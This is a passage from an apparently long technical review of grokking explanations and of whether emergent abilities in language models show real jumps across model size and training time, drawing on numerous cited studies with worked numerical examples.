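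This timescale applies only to free decay. Once the weights are small enough for the training loss to rise, the loss gradient opposes further decay, and the network moves more slowly along the edge of the region where it fits its examples. The addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied had the same learning rate and weight decay, and spent about 8,000 steps in circuit formation. Free decay would have shrunk its weights 3,000-fold in that time, so a slower process must have taken up most of the plateau.

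The best evidence for the weight-size explanation comes from changing the starting weights. Networks trained on handwritten digits normally generalise without delay. When Liu and colleagues cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and scaled up the starting weights, test accuracy rose long after training accuracy. With 1,000 film reviews and starting weights six times the usual size, a network fitted its examples within 100 steps but only began to generalise at around step 1,000, and its test accuracy rose more gradually than in arithmetic tasks.

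They also removed the delay from modular addition by starting a transformer with slightly smaller weights than usual and rescaling them after every step to keep their norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

Arithmetic networks grok even from ordinary starting weights, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how the network represents numbers. If the representation is arbitrary, the later layers must handle every pair of numbers separately, which means 12,769 cases for addition modulo 113. An orderly representation brings the number of cases closer to 113, so much smaller weights are enough. In the unconstrained run, the weight norm rose while the network memorised, then fell below its starting value as it generalised.

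The main difficulty is that changing the starting weights changes more than their size. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between norm and grokking as widely observed but the causal link as unclear. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a delay is possible only if the memorised solution has a larger norm than the general one. But their theorem assumes training with weight decay, and networks trained without it have grokked while their weights grew.

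### Competing circuits

Both the memorised solution and the general one fit the training set. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that the general solution replaces the memorised one because it needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers.

A network can always reduce its cross-entropy loss a little further by raising the score of the correct answer, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces higher scores from the same amount of weight. Training favours such a circuit because it can achieve the same loss with smaller weights. If the network learns an inefficient memorising circuit quickly and an efficient general one slowly, training will gradually shift weight from the memorising circuit to the general one.

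To check that these ingredients are sufficient, they built a simulation in which each circuit was a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength. The simulation showed grokking when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made the general circuit less efficient, the test loss never fell. When they let both circuits learn at the same speed, it fell immediately.

The explanation also implies a critical dataset size. Memorising needs more weight with every added example, while a general rule already covers the new ones. Suppose memorising needs 0.01 units of weight per example and the general circuit needs 20 units in total. Memorising then needs less weight than the general circuit with 1,000 examples (10 units) but more with 4,000 (40 units). The critical size is 2,000 examples, where both need the same amount.

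Varma and colleagues tested the assumption behind this on addition modulo 113. They found that networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorised, needed larger weights to reach a given score as the number of examples grew, while networks that used the general algorithm did not.

They also predicted an effect, which they call ungrokking, that they believed nobody had reported. If a network that has already grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising again becomes more efficient than generalising, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. They trained networks on the full table and then on subsets of it, and test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero once the subset was small enough. Because the subsets contained no new examples, the drop was not caused by new material overwriting old.

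The explanation also predicts that changing the strength of weight decay should not move the critical size, because it changes how heavily both circuits are penalised but not which is penalised less. In the experiments, the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly.

Near the critical size, the two circuits might share control, which would give middling accuracy. This was harder to find. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training equations ended at middling accuracy, and many others stayed there for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

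These predictions were risky and came true, which supports the account better than a good fit to existing curves would. But they mostly concern the network's final state. To explain the delay, the account assumes that the general circuit is slow to learn. Varma and colleagues list as open questions why it is slow and why the delay rises steeply as the dataset shrinks.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" describes its explanation's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation. The paper conjectures that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits to some extent, so that weight decay only speeds up a shift that would happen anyway. This would explain why the delay is longer when weight decay is low.

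### Features that change late

A network can fit its training set in two ways. It can reweight the features it happened to start with, or it can develop new ones. Researchers call the first kind of training lazy and the second rich. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the output is approximately a linear function of the change:

output ≈ starting output + (slopes at the start) × (change in weights).

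In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training examples lazily, with its initial features almost unchanged, and only later learns features that suit the task. This requires initial features that suit the task poorly and a dataset of intermediate size. With too few examples the network can never find the right features, and with too many it cannot fit them without generalising.

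Their main example shows where the intermediate range comes from. Each input is a list of D numbers, and the answer is half the square of the input's position along one hidden direction. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that can learn the direction needs on the order of D. For D = 100, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples. A network with 1,000 examples can therefore fit them lazily and fail on new ones, then generalise once its features have turned towards the hidden direction.

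Kumar and colleagues control how lazy the training is by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to produce the right training answers, so the network fits its examples before its features have moved much. If this explanation is right, a larger α should lengthen the delay and a small one should remove it. This happened on their main example and on modular arithmetic. Changing α alone also made grokking gradually disappear in the kind of transformer Nanda and colleagues had analysed.

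Kumar and colleagues also give counterexamples to the idea that the weights must shrink. They trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, and it generalised late while its weight norm increased. The same happened on the hidden-direction task with plain gradient descent. They argue that large starting weights produced grokking in the *Omnigrok* experiments by making training lazy, which multiplying the network's output can also do.

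The counterexamples used squared error, the squared gap between the output and a target number. The choice of loss matters because cross-entropy has no such target and keeps falling as the scores grow. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) varied the same multiplier without weight decay, in deeper networks and in networks trained with cross-entropy. Changing it affected how soon the networks fitted their examples, but no value made them generalise. Laziness may well explain why a network is slow to leave its first solution, but in these cases something else stopped the networks from leaving it at all.

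### Scores that outgrow the computer's precision

Prieto and colleagues trace that obstacle to rounding errors. To compute cross-entropy, a program first turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all answers).

In addition modulo 113, each problem has one correct answer and 112 wrong ones. Suppose the wrong answers all have the same score, and call the gap between the correct score and theirs the lead. The softmax sum, divided by the correct answer's term, is then 1 + 112 × e^(−lead). Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so once the lead passes about 21, the second term is too small to register and the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1. The loss becomes −ln 1 = 0, and the part of the gradient that comes from the correct answer's score disappears.

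Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Switching to 64-bit numbers only delays it until the lead reaches about 41.

The scores get that large because once the network has fitted its training set, every training answer is correct, and multiplying all the scores by the same constant above 1 lowers the loss without changing any answer. If the correct answer has one rival and leads it by 2, the loss is 0.127 nats, and doubling both scores cuts it to 0.018. In many networks, scaling up the weights scales up the scores in this way. Prieto and colleagues found that after fitting, the updates pointed largely along the existing weights, especially in the last layers, so most of each step went into making the network more confident.

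This gives two separate claims. The growth of the scores delays generalisation, and the rounding errors it eventually causes can stop generalisation completely.

The evidence for the second claim comes from small networks trained on modular addition without weight decay. When the networks trained on 40 percent of the addition table, test accuracy never improved. With larger training sets, they began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in. Collapse happened later with 64-bit numbers. In another experiment, the researchers took a network that was generalising and, from epoch 6,000, removed the part of the gradient that collapse would have removed. The network stopped improving in much the same way.

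They then replaced the exponential in softmax with StableMax, a function that grows much more slowly. Networks trained on 40 percent of the table now grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. This is another counterexample to the claim that weights have to shrink. The result is less conclusive about rounding, because StableMax also changes how much the network gains from scaling up its scores, and more precise arithmetic alone did not make the networks trained on 40 percent of the table grok.

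To test the first claim, Prieto and colleagues altered the update. At each step they removed the part of the gradient that points along the current weights and kept the rest:

new gradient = gradient − (its component along the weights).

With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no plateau. On addition, the altered update was also faster than the best weight decay setting found.

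This result is more like the one in *Omnigrok* than the different explanations suggest. Liu and colleagues removed the delay by holding the norm of the weights constant. Prieto and colleagues removed it by blocking the direction in which the norm grows, which leaves only updates at right angles to the weights. Such updates barely change the norm, at least under plain gradient descent with small steps. Since the two interventions do nearly the same thing, neither can show whether the size of the weights or the growth of the scores caused the delay.

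Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay without changing the training rule. Arithmetic networks usually have a separate input for each number, which makes pairs of numbers easy to memorise. When the researchers instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, training and test accuracy rose together. The arithmetic was the same, so the delay cannot be a property of modular addition alone.

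The altered update did not help everywhere. In GPT-2 small, trained for one pass over Wikipedia articles, the correct token was among the model's top five predictions 59.6 percent of the time with the altered update and 60.5 percent with the ordinary one. A language model on its first pass has not fitted its training set, so growing more confident in answers that are already right lowers its loss less.

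### Delays that can be proved

In simple enough models, researchers can prove that a delay must occur and calculate its length. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) did this in *To Grok Grokking* for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay.

If a model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, the examples determine at most 100 combinations of the weights. The other 900 combinations can take any value without affecting the training loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. They do affect predictions on new examples, and only weight decay removes them. The training error therefore falls at a speed set mainly by the data, while the test error falls later, as weight decay takes effect.

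In plain terms, Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the time to fit the training set and a lower limit on the time to generalise. When weight decay is small, the first limit doesn't depend on it, while the second is

(a constant) / (learning rate × weight decay).

The constant grows only with the logarithm of the squared starting scale. Their standard experiment used a model with the dimensions above, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For these settings, their formulas guarantee that the model fits its examples within about 1,500 steps but does not generalise before about step 12,000. Dividing weight decay by ten does not change the bound on fitting, but it raises the bound on generalising to about step 120,000. The measured times followed the same pattern.

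This comes close to proving the weight-size explanation in a model with no circuits or features to learn. It also shows the limits of that explanation, because without weight decay the 900 unconstrained combinations never shrink and the model never generalises.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that a different model can grok without weight decay. The model sorts examples into two classes. One of its inputs always indicates the class but is very faint, while many others are strong but pure noise. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, the model can classify most training examples correctly from accidental patterns in the noise. Meanwhile, it learns to use the faint input through the product of two weights, which grows slowly at first and then faster, as in the idealised parity network of Barak and colleagues.

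The delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the faint input, so halving that strength roughly doubles the delay. Starting the reliable part of the model closer to zero also lengthens the delay, but only logarithmically. Strong weight decay can hold back the faint input so much that test accuracy never reaches 95 percent. According to the formulas, this happens when weight decay is above about 0.00017 for an input strength of 0.01.

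*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports a delay in an even simpler classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary and was also trained without weight decay. The boundary soon points in the right direction, but it sits slightly off-centre if one class has more training examples close to the boundary. The offset shrinks only as the weights grow, and in the long run they grow with the logarithm of time. Halving the offset therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

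Vedantam and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the time to generalise is at least exponential in the imbalance between the classes near the boundary. This bound is far too weak to explain their experiments. Their measure of imbalance was at most about 0.14, and e^0.14 is barely more than one step, while accuracy took over a million epochs to recover. The delay also appeared only on test examples chosen to lie very close to the boundary. On ordinary test examples, accuracy was near perfect within about 100 epochs, and they state that they did not observe grokking in its usual form.

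The delays in these three models have different causes, so a proof for one of them does not establish why transformers grok.

### The run without weight decay

The division run fits some of these explanations better than others:

| Explanation | Expected result without weight decay | What would explain the division run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | no generalisation | something else shrank the weights |
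| Competing circuits | no shift to the general circuit | gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits |
| Lazy to rich training | late generalisation is possible | useful features developed slowly |
| Numerical limits | generalisation may stop early | half the table was enough data, or something interrupted the collapse |
| Ridge regression | no generalisation | the proof does not apply |
| Linear classification | late generalisation is possible | a weak but reliable signal grew slowly |

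Therefore, neither weight size nor circuit efficiency, as currently formulated, can fully explain the delay. Both remain plausible when weight decay is used, as it is in most grokking experiments. Lazy training is the easiest explanation to reconcile with the result, but its clearest cases without weight decay are shallow networks trained with squared error, whereas the division network was a two-layer transformer.

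Networks that grok without weight decay sometimes show sudden spikes in training loss, known as slingshots, and can generalise after them. Prieto and colleagues suggest that a slingshot may move the network out of softmax collapse and let it resume learning. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces the spikes to rounding in the cross-entropy calculation. The spikes disappeared when the researchers used 64-bit numbers throughout training, and also when they used them only for the scores and the loss. If both explanations apply to the division run, rounding errors could have stalled the network's learning and later restarted it.

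### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts describe different parts of one process. The solution a network finds during lazy training could be what Varma and colleagues call the memorising circuit. Growing scores could then keep the network near that solution, and weight decay could favour the more efficient solution that eventually replaces it. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, similarly suggests that the accounts may apply at different levels of analysis. Leon also cites a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola, which found that support for the accounts varies between tasks, architectures and training settings.

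Two real conflicts remain. One is over whether the weights have to shrink for grokking to occur. They don't always have to, since Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues both observed grokking with growing weights. It is less clear whether, when weight decay is on, weight size matters in its own right or only because large weights make training lazy.

An experiment combining two existing methods could test whether weight size causes the delay directly or through its effect on lazy training. Researchers would hold the weight norm at a value that normally removes the delay, then multiply the network's output by increasingly large constants. They would use squared error so that the network could not keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores. If weight size is the direct cause, the delay should not return as the multiplier grows. If it does return, weight size matters through lazy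 training.

Repeating the division run in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic would test the numerical explanation. If the network generalised sooner with 64-bit numbers, rounding errors had contributed to the delay. If it no longer generalised, the spikes had probably been helping it to do so. Recording the weight norm in the same runs would show whether the weights shrank before the network generalised, as the weight-size explanation requires.

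The other disagreement is over what weight decay does. Varma and colleagues argue that it favours efficient circuits, while Prieto and colleagues argue that it mainly stops the scores from growing and prevents rounding errors. Researchers could test this with an ungrokking experiment, in which they continue training a grokked network on a very small part of the table, with weight decay off and StableMax in place to prevent collapse. If the network went back to memorising, gradient descent must favour the more efficient circuit even without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues suspect. If it kept generalising after very long training, the pressure towards efficient circuits probably comes from weight decay, and the division run would need another explanation.

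## Do jumps across model sizes survive a continuous score?

If a jump between small and large models comes only from a coarse metric, it should disappear when researchers score the same answers on a continuous one. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that this happens for GPT-3's arithmetic and several LaMDA tasks. Other researchers have since found jumps that remain under a continuous score, and some argue that a smooth score can hide a real change.

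### Ability plotted against loss

Model size is an imperfect guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on more text can overtake a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted ability against pretraining loss. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion weights, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text.

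On each of the 12 test sets, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a collection of Chinese exams), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and the 28 smaller models never did much better than guessing.

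For a fixed amount of training text, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. Suppose the loss is 2.7 with 1 billion weights, 2.2 with 10 billion and 1.95 with 100 billion, and models do better than guessing only when their loss is below 2.2. Then only models with more than 10 billion weights do better than guessing, even though the loss falls smoothly as size increases.

Scores climbed gradually past the threshold, so the part to explain is the flat stretch before it. Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, and improvement still began at the same point. They did not do this for the two mathematics sets, where exact-match scoring could still be missing early progress.

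The link between loss and ability can also depend on the training data. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who trained two copies of the same 7-billion-weight model further on Basque, one with some English text mixed in. The copies ended up predicting Basque text equally well, but only the one trained with English showed a jump in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This is compatible with the finding of Du and colleagues, who kept the training text the same, but their loss threshold of 2.2 may not apply to models trained on other data.

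### Telling right from wrong

Du and colleagues also object to the continuous scores that earlier researchers had used. As Wei and colleagues had noticed, the probability of the correct option can rise without the model getting any better at choosing it. Here are two invented models answering a yes-or-no question to which the answer is "yes":

| | "Yes" | "No" | Anything else | Loss on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
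| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 3.91 nats |
| Larger model | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.20 nats |

The larger model's loss on the correct answer is 2.7 nats lower because it has learned that the question calls for a yes or a no. But both models still give the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one, by a ratio of three to two. A smooth fall in this loss would show progress in recognizing what form the answer should take, but not in answering the question.

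The Brier score has a similar weakness. With four options, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A model that always answers A with certainty scores 1.5 on average if the correct answers are evenly spread, while one that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores twice as well, although neither uses the question. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress. In their models, the Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but fell below 0.75 only afterwards.

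Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks whose jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided the score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, and much of the smooth curve shows models becoming less confident in wrong answers. However, a single model above the guessing level is not enough to tell how abruptly the ability appeared.

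The three researchers who made the metric argument later helped test five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). The study measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. When the score was the correct answer's share of the probability on the listed options, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40 percent of questions. The Brier score did not restore the relationship, and accuracy weakened it further.

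The cause is the probability that the model gives to the wrong options. If it gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4, it answers correctly when the rest is spread evenly, but wrongly when one wrong option gets all 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that averaging scores over many questions does not cancel out such shifts. For multiple-choice tests, whether a score compares right answers with wrong ones therefore matters more than whether it is continuous, and the scores that make this comparison follow compute less closely.

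### When only the exact answer counts

Wei defends exact scoring with the example of 15 + 23, arguing that someone who asks for the sum wants 38 and that any partial credit for 37 is arbitrary. Wei accepts that a smooth substitute would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict a larger model's exact score. In 2023, researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with a thousandth of its compute, but they could not predict other behaviours even from models with half its compute.

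*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures very small rates of exact success instead of using a substitute score. Its method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly until it gets one or two answers right or reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. If the first correct answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 0.005 percent, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

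They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion weights and found that these tiny success rates rose steadily with size. They then used the smaller models to predict the success rates of the largest:

| Task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code), first set of models | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second set of models | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.35% |
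| Emoji Movie | 0.31% | 0.26% |

Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, so a steady rise in its success rate is good evidence that small models can improve at a task while appearing unable to do it. But all of these success rates are low, so the predictions cover only the flat beginning of the curve. The models were too small to show whether the trend continues through the steep part.

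*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) offers more evidence that continuous scores can be useful. It cites DataDecide, a set of controlled training runs in which such scores made benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval over 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the target compute. However, DataDecide addresses which training data will produce the better large model, which is easier to predict than when an ability will appear.

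### Tasks with many steps

Even smooth improvement can produce a threshold that matters in practice. Barak, who worked on the parity experiments, argues this in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory. His example is an athlete whose jump height increases gradually with training, while their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises steeply.

The exact-match formula also applies to a long chain of reasoning, with steps in place of tokens. With 100 independent steps, raising the accuracy per step from 95 to 99 percent raises the success rate from 0.6 to 37 percent. Barak points out that nobody knows how to break many real tasks into steps before solving them, so a forecaster cannot score the steps individually.

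Hu and colleagues prove a limit on what multiple steps can explain. If success on a task follows a simple scaling law, −ln(success rate) falls by the same factor every time model size increases tenfold. For a task with two independent steps, the values for the steps add up. In this invented case, one step improves quickly with size and the other slowly:

| Model size | −ln(success), fast-improving step | −ln(success), slow-improving step | Total | Both steps right |
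|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 72% |

The success rate jumps between the first two rows, as Barak expects. But the total falls by a factor of 6.9 and then by only 3.9, because the slow step comes to make up most of it. Combining steps makes the success rate rise steeply but does not make the total's fall accelerate.

Hu and colleagues found that improvement did speed up with model size on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that require learning an unusual pattern from examples. They suggest that a model may have several circuits for the same task, and that one which improves faster with size eventually takes over. Their evidence is limited, because they used only 20 questions per task. A formula with two circuits also has more adjustable numbers than a formula with one, so it should fit better even if the explanation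 is wrong. They call their own test of the idea superficial.

### Curves that stay sharp

Berti and colleagues argue that some of the rescored GPT-3 curves are not smooth. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo enlarged the arithmetic tests, they also plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, which can make a large jump look small. For longer answers, accuracy rose from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent as models grew from under 10 billion weights to over 100 billion.

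The size of this step does not settle the matter, because the exact-match formula also predicts a steep rise between models so far apart in size. More seriously, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reported no statistical test of how well their formula fitted the results.

Loss itself sometimes changes abruptly as models grow. Wei points to a BIG-Bench task in which models write words in the International Phonetic Alphabet. The loss on this task departs sharply from its earlier trend in larger models, which harsh scoring of wrong answers cannot explain.

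The clearest case of a jump that survives a continuous score is in factual knowledge. According to Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and found that memorisation changed abruptly with both model size and the share of biographies. Below a critical share, models memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The changes were still abrupt when the researchers measured validation loss, which is a continuous score.

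Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. Training devotes a model's capacity to whatever reduces the total loss most. In a small model, that is web text rather than the biographies. As the model grows, using the extra capacity for web text reduces the loss by less and less, and at some size using it for the biographies reduces the loss more. A smooth increase in capacity therefore produces an abrupt change in what the model learns.

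### One training run per size

Most plots of ability against size show a single trained model at each size. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size, which differed only in their random seeds. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the help of position markers, and were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

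At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy generally rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Suppose that 30 percent of runs succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next, and that at either size successful runs score 90 percent and failed ones score 5 percent. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of seeing accuracy rise from 5 to 90 percent, a 12 percent chance of seeing it fall from 90 to 5 percent, and a 46 percent chance of seeing no change. The average over many runs rises from 30.5 to 56 percent, although neither the successful models nor the failed ones have improved.

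Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens, and the results still fell into two groups. There was also a real threshold in size. The successful group appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A plot with one run per size would therefore probably place the threshold too high.

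Training full language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. For each set-up, they made 80 copies of a model, reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, copies of the half-billion-weight model split into one group near 0 percent accuracy and another at or above 25 percent, the level of guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model all scored around 25 percent or higher.

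A model that scores near zero on a four-option test is not giving valid answers, so the split mostly reflects whether models have learned the answer format rather than how much they know. Even so, the loss on MMLU questions also formed separate clusters, while the loss on the general training text did not.

### Results from larger collections of models

Recent studies with more models have found both smooth and irregular curves. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion weights. They found that accuracy on 12 benchmarks approximately followed

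−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α,

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula has the same shape as the one Hu and colleagues derived for model size. It predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within 2 percentage points on average, and to within 5.6 points on GSM8K.

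This partly meets Wei's demand, because the formula predicts the exact score directly. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so it describes how an ability grows after it has appeared and provides no evidence on whether it appeared abruptly.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. Some of the other 28 showed a sudden breakthrough, but on others performance got worse, fluctuated or had no clear trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used a different number of answer choices.

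*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the records of open models, because tasks behave differently from one another. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard S-shaped curve.

In the largest comparison, summarised by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any benchmark. This is good evidence against a universal size at which models acquire an ability, but weaker evidence against jumps within a single family, because the models differ in training data and methods. If each family jumps at a different size, the average across families will rise gradually.

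### Evidence that would decide a case

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a direct test. Researchers would score models of many sizes with both the original metric and a continuous one, fit a curve to the models below the jump, and use it to predict the size at which the jump occurs. A break in the continuous score would count as a genuine discontinuity. One suggested score, the log-probability of the correct answer, can improve on multiple-choice questions even if the model gets no better at choosing the correct option. For these questions, the score should compare the correct option with the other options, and the plot should mark the score expected from guessing.

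Researchers should also separate easy questions from hard ones, as Zhao recommends in the monograph on deep learning theory. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo (2024), who found that as models grew, performance on hard MMLU questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and rose again. The two trends can cancel out, so the total score stays flat and then rises suddenly once both are rising.

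With closely spaced model sizes, the same training data throughout and several seeds per size, the possible explanations predict different results:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The trend in small models predicts the exact score through the steep part of the curve | The jump comes from the metric or from combining many steps |
| A score that compares right and wrong answers stays at the guessing level and then rises at the same size in nearly every run | The ability has a real size threshold |
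| Runs of the same size split into successes and failures, and the share of successes grows steadily | The jump reflects which runs the researcher happened to train |
| Easy and hard questions follow different smooth curves | The jump comes from averaging over the test |

Nobody can afford to train enough copies of the largest models to look for the third pattern. Researchers can still test for the other patterns if developers publish, for every model in a family, the probability of each answer option and repeated attempts at each open-ended question.

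## Do jumps during training pass stricter tests of sharpness?

Four tests can help determine how abrupt a change during training is, a question that comparisons between model sizes do not answer. Researchers can score the change on a continuous metric, plot it on a linear time axis, look for jumps hidden by averaging, or check whether it becomes sharper in larger systems, as physicists require of a phase transition. Grokking and the early rise in in-context learning give different results on these tests.

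### A continuous score

In the division run of Power and colleagues, the loss on unseen equations rose for most of the accuracy plateau, so accuracy alone did not show that the model's predictions were getting worse. The loss began to fall at about the step where accuracy began to rise.

If accuracy had been hiding steady improvement, the loss would have started falling much earlier. Suppose the correct answer has one rival, and call the difference between their scores the lead. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−lead)). If the lead grows at a constant rate, the two measures behave as follows:

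| Lead | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in nats | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Top answer | wrong | wrong | tied | right | right |

Accuracy jumps in the middle, after the loss has fallen by more than nine nats. The division run shows no such early fall. The network may have been changing internally during the plateau, but its answers to unseen equations were not steadily improving.

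The exact-match argument does not apply directly to the in-context learning score either, because the score is a difference of losses, and loss changes even with very early progress. If a model raises the probability of a repeated name from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100, its loss on that name falls by 6.2 nats, even though its top guess is probably still wrong. A slow improvement in copying should therefore raise the score well before the model copies reliably.

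### An ordinary time axis

With training steps on a linear axis, the rise in the division run may fill most of the plot. The reported step counts give only an upper limit on how long the whole rise took, so the steepest part could be much shorter.

The modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues gives a sharper curve. Its loss on unseen equations dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. On a plot ending at epoch 14,000, that drop would take up a third of the width with a linear axis, but only 4 percent with a logarithmic axis starting at epoch 1.

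The in-context learning score changes in the opposite way. Because it rises early, it looks steeper on an ordinary axis.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for jumps on an ordinary axis from the start. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five random seeds, and sampled its output throughout 600 epochs of training. They counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve, while the loss stayed smooth. The number of distinct incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then collapsed. In one example, the model first wrote "y", then briefly "yo", and then "you".

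The share of the axis that a change occupies depends on when the researchers stopped training. Dividing the length of the change by the time before it avoids this problem:

| Change | Begins | Ends | Length ÷ time before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division, Power and colleagues | about 100,000 steps | close to 1,000,000 steps | up to 9 |
| Addition, Nanda and colleagues | 9,400 epochs | 14,000 epochs | up to 0.5 |
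| In-context learning score, Olsson and colleagues | 1 to 2.5 billion tokens | 3 to 5 billion tokens | 1 to 2 |
| Word statistics, Hong and Hong | about 230 epochs | 250 to 400 epochs | 0.1 to 0.7 |

By this measure, the most famous grokking curve is the least sharp of the four. In-context learning rises over a period that is short compared with a full training run but at least as long as the training that came before it.

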